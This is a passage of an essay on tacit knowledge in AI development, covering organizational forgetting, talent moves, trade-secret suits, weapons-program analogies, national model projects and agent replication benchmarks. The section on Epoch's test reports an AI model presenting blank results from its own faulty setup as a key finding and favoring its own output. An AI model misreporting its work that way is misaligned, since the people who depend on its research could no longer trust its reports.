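Skill at pretraining also did not guarantee a successful product. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and Lockwood thinks GPT-4.5 did not justify its running costs. Researchers had also developed the techniques behind reasoning models around September 2024, before GPT-4.5 was released. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. That made experience with giant pretraining runs less valuable for a time, though OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in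 2026.

### How firms forget

Firms can also lose what they have learned, and the best-known measurement of this comes from aircraft. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's records of the labor that went into 238 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Hours per plane fell, as Arrow would have expected, until the 112th plane took about a sixth as many as the first. Then they rose, even though Lockheed had built more planes than ever. Benkard's explanation is that experience decays:

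*E*ₜ = 0.96 × *E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁,

where *E*ₜ is the stock of experience in month *t* and *q*ₜ₋₁ is the number of planes finished in the month before. Labor per plane is proportional to *E*^(−0.63), so doubling the stock cuts labor by about 35%. Only 61% of the stock (0.96¹²) survives a year. If a factory stopped for a year, its next plane would need about 36% more labor than if it had resumed at once.

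A firm can lose know-how even if no worker forgets anything. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and firms often cannot rehire workers they have laid off. The union contract also let senior workers take over junior workers' jobs during layoffs, and one job opening could move as many as ten people to new positions. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience with one version of the plane applied to a version with a shorter fuselage, so the first plane of the new version took about 25% more labor.

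If experience decays in this way, a long production history is worth less than it seems. A firm that builds the same number of planes every month can never hold more than 25 months' worth of experience, because 1/(1 − 0.96) is 25. A newcomer that matched its output would have 62% as much experience after two years and 77% after three. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), in *Learning‐by‐Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, modeled competition between firms that both learn and forget. They found that forgetting does not simply cancel learning, and that together they can lead to aggressive pricing.

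Benkard probably overstated the loss. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes later work by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs for the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They could explain its cost increases by parts shortages, strikes and airlines that needed parts from unfinished planes. Costs soon returned to normal after strikes, they argued, because supervisors had stayed at work and kept the knowledge. When they applied the same model to the L-1011, forgetting mattered much less, although they had to use a stand-in for Lockheed's parts shortages.

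Training a model also differs from assembling an airliner. Benkard notes that aircraft workers learn by repeating tasks, while engineers in industries such as semiconductors learn mainly by adjusting the process. A setting that an engineer has written into code remains after the engineer leaves, though the reasons for it are more easily lost.

Meta may have lost some of this knowledge. By early 2025 it had trained OPT and three generations of Llama, and it had far more chips than most competitors. But Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the 14 researchers credited on the first Llama paper had left within six months of its publication, and that a separate, more commercial group had built Llama 4. Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 and held back the largest, Behemoth. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*,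 Meta postponed Behemoth to June and then to the fall or later, and its engineers were struggling to improve it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole organization.

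Departures cannot be the full explanation, because Meta trained Llama 3 successfully after most of the original authors had left. Llama 4 was Meta's first Llama to use a mixture of experts, so some of the team's experience may not have applied, as with Lockheed's shorter plane. Lambert mentions a widespread rumor that the Llama organization collapsed because researchers fought for their own ideas inside a hierarchy. If the rumor is true, Meta had the knowledge but could not agree on how to use it.

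### Why followers still pay for experiments

Companies that follow the leaders still spend heavily on research. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Both are short of chips, and Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. If the two companies had been able to learn everything they needed from papers, rumors and released models, they could have put nearly all their chips into the final runs.

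Epoch AI concludes that the knowledge spilling over from the leaders is not enough to replace experiments, but the spending does not show what kind of knowledge is missing. Some of the experiments may retest published methods on the companies' own data and hardware, as the Allen Institute had to do when it moved its post-training recipe to OLMo 2. Others may repeat failures that the leaders never reported. The companies also invent their own methods, which would take experiments even if the leaders published everything. A company that has built several generations of models can skip tests it has already run if it kept the results and the designs have not changed too much. Epoch AI estimates that even a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would move on.

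Some newcomers have nevertheless started quickly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021, and within the year they had built the infrastructure to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had no earlier models of its own, but its founders included people who had worked on GPT-3. Its example shows that a group can take its experience to a new company and rebuild the tools without the original code, but not that a group without such experience could do the same.

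The Chinese companies are a better test of that. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's remark that some Chinese developers of leading models started only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took just six months to roughly match the best open models. Wu and colleagues report that the delivery company Meituan has trained a model with 560 billion parameters. An organization evidently doesn't need a long history to get that far. But these companies were aiming at a level that others had already reached and partly documented, and they could use open weights and public software. Lambert was also comparing them with the best open models, which trailed the best closed ones. None of these examples shows a newcomer without experienced staff overtaking the leading companies.

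Epoch AI gives a similar case from biology. A small academic team used limited public information to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. As with o1, it helped to know that the method worked.

### Measuring what people carry

If know-how moves with people, companies should gain when they hire from firms that have more of it. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) tests this with 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. It counts anyone whose job title or description contained certain keywords as an AI worker, which gives about 1.2 million people. It then traces moves into 3,502 listed companies from nearly 16,000 other firms.

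For each company, Wang and colleagues calculated how much AI work went on at the firms it had hired from over the previous five years:

pool = Σ *p*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the company's AI hires who came from firm *i* and *a*ᵢ is the share of firm *i*'s staff who do AI work. Suppose a company hires three people from a firm where AI workers are 10% of the staff and one from a firm where they are 2%. Its pool is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%. Wang and colleagues then tested whether companies with larger pools sold more, given the same materials, capital and labor.

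Firms with a larger pool had slightly higher sales: the coefficient was about 0.005, so doubling the pool went with about 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies of ordinary computing staff found effects of 2–3% on the same scale. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the AI effect as two to three times larger because they compare the effects per worker. AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce, while computing staff were about 2%.

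Better companies may attract people from better places, so Wang and colleagues tried to isolate moves that had other causes. For example, American states differ in how strictly they enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors, and stricter states have less movement. Estimates based on those differences had the same direction as the original ones but were so much larger that Wang and colleagues interpreted only the direction. They also compared companies within an industry rather than tracking changes within each company, so lasting differences in quality between companies could still account for some of the effect.

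Wang and colleagues also report that companies gained mainly by hiring from "flat" firms and firms that experiment a lot. They attribute this to employees who have done many kinds of work and so bring more with them. But they measured flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, with levels capped at 12. A firm with 60,000 employees and 12 levels therefore scores 5,000, while a startup with 50 employees and 5 levels scores 10. The flatness result may mean only that companies gained by hiring from large firms.

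The study provides little direct evidence about frontier models. Most of the 1.2 million people never trained a large language model, the companies they joined were all publicly listed, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and the data end in 2023. The study also cannot distinguish between the skills and the secrets that people brought to their new employers.

### Young teams in China

Many leading Chinese developers rely on students rather than veterans, which suggests that experience is not the most important factor in catching up with the frontier. Lambert reported in Interconnects after his May 2026 visits that students were a large proportion of the core contributors at all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter whose writer made the same trip, describes internships of one to two years with full access to data, compute and systems. Most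 of the interns had studied only in China, so they had probably not learned the work at an American company.

Lambert thinks inexperience can help. Students learn new material quickly, have fewer fixed ideas about what should work, and accept dull tasks that improve the final model. He heard that some American companies have had to pay a top researcher to stop complaining that an idea had been left out. He also thinks this culture suits problems that someone elsewhere has already shown to be solvable, and Chinese researchers debate whether it produces new fields. His evidence comes from short visits, and a reader who said he worked at one of the companies replied that rivalry between the companies is real and that staff may have hidden it from a visitor.

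Job advertisements support the impression that staff at Chinese companies are young. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience and American ones for 5.5. Part of the gap comes from counting advertisements for new graduates as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. Advertisements do not show who was hired or who leads the teams. A few experienced leaders could train many students, which is how Polanyi expected skill to spread.

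American AI companies also have reasons to pay for experience that are unrelated to its value to a rival. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open jobs and 7% of OpenAI's. Many of the others involved selling AI to companies and helping them use it.

Lambert was told that researchers in China move between companies about as freely as those in the United States. Know-how can therefore spread within China even if few people bring it from abroad. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay is one likely reason, since early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leading companies also benefit when staff move, because they can hire people from smaller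 companies and universities as easily as they lose staff.

### Inside information and the law

Some of what moves between companies is news. In Buck and Anders, Buck Shlegeris estimates that working inside a frontier company is worth 2.5 months of foresight. He reached this figure by imagining a choice between a job at such a company and a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise learn some months later, and asking how many months would make the two equally useful. Company employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

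The estimate covers only information that helps make AI safe, and leaves out the benefit of using unreleased models. Shlegeris also talks to company researchers all the time, and some of them let slip what seem to be important secrets, so a less connected outsider would gain more from the job. But an employee sees only part of one company. In the past some secrets lasted longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1 quiet for about ten months. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the RL method behind o1.

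Shlegeris ranks algorithms and architecture as the least important things insiders know, though a competitor would probably disagree. His estimate covers what a person could be told but leaves out skills that take practice. He expects insiders' advantage to shrink while competition forces companies to release quickly, and to grow if one company pulls far ahead by using AI in its own research.

The law does little to stop experienced people from taking their skills to a rival. About 85% of the job advertisements from leading American developers are for San Francisco, and California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors. Companies there can still sue over trade secrets. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get confidential information, including source code.

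Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). In March she refused xAI a six-month pause to investigate, saying it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

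The new complaint centered on xAI's allegation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, had disclosed secrets about its Grok chatbot while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the complaint for good on June 15. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Lin also observed that asking candidates about their previous work is routine in hiring (Konduparty, 2026).

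Lin ruled on whether xAI's allegations amounted to a case, so the court never established what Li told OpenAI. xAI had also sued an engineer separately, and a company can still sue a former employee who takes files. To hold the new employer responsible, though, it needs evidence beyond a group of departures and some interview questions.

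## Tacit knowledge as a barrier for states and smaller groups

Sociologists and historians have studied several nuclear and biological weapons programs in which governments tried to copy technology from documents. Most of these programs had money and political backing, and some had another country's papers. They still ran into delays, which show what can go wrong even when a state has the written knowledge.

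### Copying the first atomic bombs

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. The textbooks would survive, but a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

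Mackenzie and Spinardi's main historical evidence, described in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, is how slowly other countries copied the American design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. With Stalin's full support, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also tried to copy it. Although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, the British project took longer than the American one and ended with a noticeably different design.

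Those four years also include work that had little to do with missing skill, because the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war. An American case comes closer to showing the effect of skill alone. In 1952 the US government set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that Livermore's first two tests failed. But its designers had deliberately avoided Los Alamos's designs, so the failures show that a new team struggled to do something new, not that it would have failed to copy an existing weapon.

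The American laboratories later put much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines. But designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not replace human judgment. According to Dennis, the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, and even at the height of the Cold War only about 50 people were at that level. Between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests checked the programs' predictions, and designers were often satisfied with a result within 25% of the forecast.

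Dennis does not think a lack of tacit knowledge stops a determined state, but he expects the state's program to fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. He also describes how know-how gets built into equipment. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA reliably with the polymerase chain reaction, and now they buy a machine and learn to operate it. Shared training libraries have similarly built some of the skills of AI engineers into software.

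### Organization and continuity in biological programs

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar, reached a similar view of biological weapons by studying past programs as organizations. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a program can gather the necessary information and experts and still fail, because success also depends on intangible factors. In her book of the same name (2015), she found that such programs rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

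Her clearest example is a transfer within the Soviet Union. One institute developed a weapon and sent extensive written protocols to a production plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make the process work. They learned what was missing only when people from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. Both sites belonged to the same state, and their staff wanted the transfer to succeed, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the difficulty.

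Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, distinguishes individual knowledge from that of teams and organizations. People who work together for a long time build up knowledge that none of them has alone, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Management can help people learn from each other or prevent it. Most covert programs start with little relevant expertise and organize themselves to avoid detection, which makes learning harder.

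Other researchers think this protection is weakening. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey go further in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), writing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, Brent and McKelvey reason that what people call tacit knowledge can be divided into separate abilities, and that AI models may be able to put guidance for each of them into words.

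One of Brent and McKelvey's examples is a man without scientific training who completed a demanding technical project using what he found online. According to his notes, written instructions were not enough, and he had to troubleshoot repeatedly and adapt to what he had. The case shows that persistence can sometimes replace an apprenticeship, but a single success cannot show how often others try the same thing and fail.

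Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this view treats all tacit knowledge as tips that someone could state. People without basic skills cannot tell whether a model's advice is wrong, and even correct instructions have to be adapted to local conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial, gives her some support. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with help from either language models or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the language-model group finished the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. With so few finishers, about four people against five, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its combined estimate was that language models increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have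 come out since.

### How far the comparison fits AI

AI training recipes are easier to transfer than laboratory processes. A plant in Kazakhstan differs from an institute in Russia in its equipment, supplies and staff, while a program gives much the same result wherever it runs. Recipes still need some adaptation. The Allen Institute had to find new learning rates before its post-training recipe worked on OLMo 2, but its engineers could find them by running a search and then copy the values exactly.

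AI developers also learn from mistakes more quickly than weapons designers, who had a limited number of full tests, each a major undertaking. An AI engineer can train a small model, check its loss and try again, so someone who lacks know-how can acquire a lot of it cheaply.

The largest training runs are more like weapons tests. Developers cannot afford to repeat a run like Beam's to compare designs, so they rely on predictions from small models, much as weapons designers relied on their programs. In both cases, people need experience to know when these predictions will fail at full scale, and a team gets few chances to gain it. The historical cases are therefore most relevant to the judgment that very large runs require.

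The comparison does not hold at all for finished models. Fuchs's documents described a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make one. Someone with a model's weights has the working product and needs only enough chips to run it. A small group that downloads an open-weight model gets a capability it could not have built, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would get the same benefit.

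### Secrets that fit in a conversation

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND studied the theft of knowledge about how to build models. They define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether in pretraining, in post-training or in running the finished model. The definition includes code, internal documents and what experts carry in their heads, so it combines withheld knowledge with tacit knowledge. It excludes weights, raw datasets and methods that are already public.

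Their evidence is mainly expert judgment. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists in AI and security rated how feasible various kinds of theft were for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states, and how well different protections would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings, adjusted their proposed security levels where protection looked too weak or too strong, and checked the results against published cases. They did not try to measure how much any theft would help the recipient.

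Experts at a workshop found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Some of the most important insights are short. Participants said that the attention mechanism behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They worried most about people, including employees who reveal information by accident, and concluded that technical controls alone would not be enough.

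This seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, who found that even a detailed description of a bomb saved little time. Part of the explanation is that an insight is, by definition, something a person has already recognized, and they can usually describe it. An engineer's sense that a loss curve looks wrong is also know-how, but nobody can learn it by overhearing a conversation. A competent team could use the transformer from a description, even though discovering it took skill and luck. DeepSeek's clipping limit of 10 is a more recent example of a secret that can be stated in one sentence.

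Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. Cohen and Levinthal made the same point about absorptive capacity. Unlike stolen weights, which work immediately, a stolen insight can improve every model the recipient builds afterward. Leaked training methods therefore help a rival near the frontier far more than a small group or a state that is just starting.

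How much a rival gains by stealing methods depends on how much of the leader's advantage comes from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and year-old methods would have an effective disadvantage of about thirtyfold. Stealing everything the leader had learned in that year would reduce it to tenfold. A rival with equal compute would catch up completely, provided it could put the methods into practice.

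Companies can limit leaks by dividing up knowledge so that few employees see a complete method. The RAND researchers treat this as the central principle of protection, but they accept that its strictest levels would restrict travel, communication and remote work, and change how companies operate. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history, covert weapons programs learned slowly partly because secrecy kept people apart. An AI company that copied their habits might protect its existing methods but discover fewer new ones.

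### Falling costs

Followers can also wait, because the same capability gets cheaper every year. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, summarizes a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown. They report that training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware improvements doubled the calculation a dollar could buy about every two years, and better algorithms halved the calculation needed about every nine months.

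Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes a smaller investment, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead. Falling costs therefore spread old capabilities without removing the leaders' advantage.

A small calculation shows how this works. Together, the two rates cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If two developers have the same methods and one spends a tenth as much, it reaches any given capability

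log 10 / log 3.6 ≈ 1.8 years

after the other. By then the leader has also had 1.8 years of progress, so the gap stays the same. If the smaller developer also learns every new algorithm a year late, the delay grows to about 2.5 years. In this example, a year's lag in knowledge costs about nine months, less than a tenfold gap in spending does.

The model treats spending as constant and, in its basic version, has everyone benefit equally from new methods. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some improvements private, which lengthens the delay. Followers gain if performance approaches a ceiling, since leaders then have less room to improve. They also gain if a leader releases a model's weights, because they can download it without paying to train it.

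### What national projects achieved

The United Arab Emirates and Switzerland have both funded national models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The 180-billion-parameter model was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twelve times GPT-3's compute. It was among the strongest open-weight models at the time but was weaker than GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. The institute had money and chips, and it got part of its expertise by working with LightOn, a French company.

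Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a fully open language model, in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training at that scale takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of what Meta had reported for the largest Llama 3.1 model more than a year earlier. The Swiss team had the skill to complete a large run but far less compute than the leading companies.

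South Korea's program is the most ambitious of the three. It began in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading frontier models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026, the four remaining teams had all built models that scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. The startup Motif Technologies scored 47, the tenth-highest result in the world and the best from outside the United States and China. The government still cut Motif, mainly because it scored lower on practical use, according to Lee (2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

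The surviving teams gained experience quickly. SK Telecom increased its model's size from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion, and its average score on 14 tests rose by 32 percentage points. LG AI Research improved more slowly. Its co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, said that building a much larger model had been unavoidable and that the team would use its accumulated know-how to reach its final target (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). He had an obvious reason to present a modest gain as an investment, but his account fits Arrow's theory of learning. Nam quotes an industry official who also credits the project with expanding the country's pool of talent.

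Chips were scarcer. Lee reports that the government supplied about 768 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in the first half of 2026 and planned to supply about 1,000 in the second. Even if each team had 1,000 GPUs as fast as Reflection's, it would need about 14 months to match the total chip time of Beam's pretraining and RL. The companies may also have used their own chips.

The government later acknowledged that rapid advances elsewhere, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had changed the situation. It still plans to finish the original project, but now says it aims to bring the models closer to widely used open-weight ones. It will also spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a separate frontier program from March 2027 (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Of that, 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion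 won will pay for training data, and companies must match the investment (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The budget suggests that officials see chips as the main shortage, which agrees with Cottier's ranking of compute ahead of expertise. It is weak evidence about skill, though, because a government can't buy ten years of experience the way it buys GPUs.

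Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A target of 95% of the best model's performance moves whenever a leading developer releases a new model, so a team can improve quickly and still miss it. A fixed target, such as matching the best model of a year ago, gets easier to reach as costs fall, papers appear and other developers release weights. South Korea has shown that a country can train very large models within about a year of starting a national program. The new program's stated aim is to compete with leading Chinese open-source models, which trail the best closed ones.

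## Tests of AI agents that replicate and run research

An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act on the results, is in much the same position as a laser builder who has only papers to work from. Experimenters can give an agent a paper and test how much of the work it can reproduce from the text.

### Rebuilding a paper's results

OpenAI released a test of this kind, PaperBench, in April 2025. It uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets the text of a paper and has to write all the code itself, without looking at the authors' code, and finish with a script that reruns the experiments. OpenAI runs the script on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the work against a checklist that OpenAI wrote with the paper's authors. The checklists have 8,316 items in all, arranged as trees. Each item at the bottom scores 1 or 0, and each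 branch gets the weighted average of what lies below it:

*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Suppose a test gives a paper's method a weight of 2, and its training runs and final results weights of 1 each. An agent that codes the method correctly, completes half the runs and matches none of the results scores (2 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 62.5%. An agent can therefore get a respectable score even when its replication fails.

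Scores in early 2025 were low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13%, which rose to 24% when OpenAI changed the setup so that o1 could not stop early. OpenAI also had people with machine learning doctorates, or studying for them, attempt three of the papers. Their best attempts reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1. o1 led in the first hours, but the people overtook it after about a day. It wrote a lot of code quickly but was poor at working out how to improve it.

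PaperBench is an easier test than it looks of whether papers contain enough detail to replicate their results. The original researchers clarified vague points in their papers, which filled in some of the kinds of detail that Henderson's and Engstrom's teams had struggled without. The agents also had a single GPU, so they did not encounter the problems of large runs. The models tested are now about two years old.

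### Longer tasks and tasks without a checker

METR tracks progress by timing skilled people on each task and then fitting a curve for a model's chance of success:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time people need and *k* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If *H* were 27 hours and *k* were 0.6, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.7 hours.

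Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks have been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and they usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimization.

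Two reanalyses of METR's earlier data support the trend more strongly than the exact time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour estimate would mean anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

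A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, but much of the know-how in AI development concerns work that a program cannot check. METR therefore had models design new evaluations for its own researchers to judge. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America piece relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of them useful. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

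*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing charts, with the results graded as an employee's would be. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was to give the models it was testing in a pilot experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first, as Sengupta did when his loss came out too low.

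Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The models failed every task partly because of how the tasks were selected. Epoch AI had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

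### Predicting how a run will go

Engineers save compute by stopping training runs that look hopeless, a judgment that Hugging Face and OpenAI staff made partly by feel. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can make this judgment. They collected 682 public training runs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, and 232 that individuals had uploaded to Hugging Face's website. The model receives the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and some of the code, and predicts the curve's value at eight later points.

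The baseline is to assume that the curve stays where it is. Skill is roughly

*S* = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value),

so a forecast that is off by 0.07 where repeating the last value would be off by 0.20 scores 0.65. The team compared 11 language models with eight forecasting programs, including curve fitters, which see only the numbers. The table shows the best score of each type.

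| Kind of run | Language model | Curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| RL | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Individuals' uploads | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The end of a smooth loss curve is mostly predictable from the earlier part, so the first two rows provide little evidence about know-how. The models had a large advantage on RL rewards, which are noisy. About a third of Claude Opus 5's lead came from reading the description and code. Without them, it scored 0.33.

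Zhao and colleagues also did 72 training runs of their own on a small model, in which some changes took effect only after the part of the curve that the forecasters saw. One change froze the model's vocabulary table from step 150. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in this way, whereas picking whichever run was ahead when the forecast was made was right in 46% of them. Anyone who knows how training works would guess that freezing part of a model does harm, but the amount is harder to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the loss would rise by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116.

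In ten sets of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used its forecasts to choose one run per set to finish, and the chosen runs ended very close to the best available loss. Continuing whichever runs were currently leading took much more training to get as close, so the forecasts saved 34% of the budget in one group of sets and 43% in the other. They saved nothing on fine-tuning or RL.

The models were worst at spotting runs that were about to fail. Shortly before a failure, the best model rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, every monitor caught fewer than half of the failures, except one that tracked the signal they had used to label many of those failures. Spotting failures early was the skill the OPT, BLOOM and Marin teams needed most. The plotted numbers may contain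 no warning of failure. Zhao and colleagues didn't test human forecasters, so their results don't show whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

Access to records of earlier runs helped most. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of three similar runs cut its error by 39% when it could draw on a collection of 1,726 runs, but by only about 10% when the collection had 17. Letting the models work as agents, with a programming environment and a literature search, made each forecast 2 to 18 times as expensive and rarely improved it. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on public runs. It matched the best language model on loss curves, but on RL it did worse than repeating the last value. So a small group can already download some of this judgment, but only for the kinds of runs that the public record covers well.

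### What the companies report about themselves

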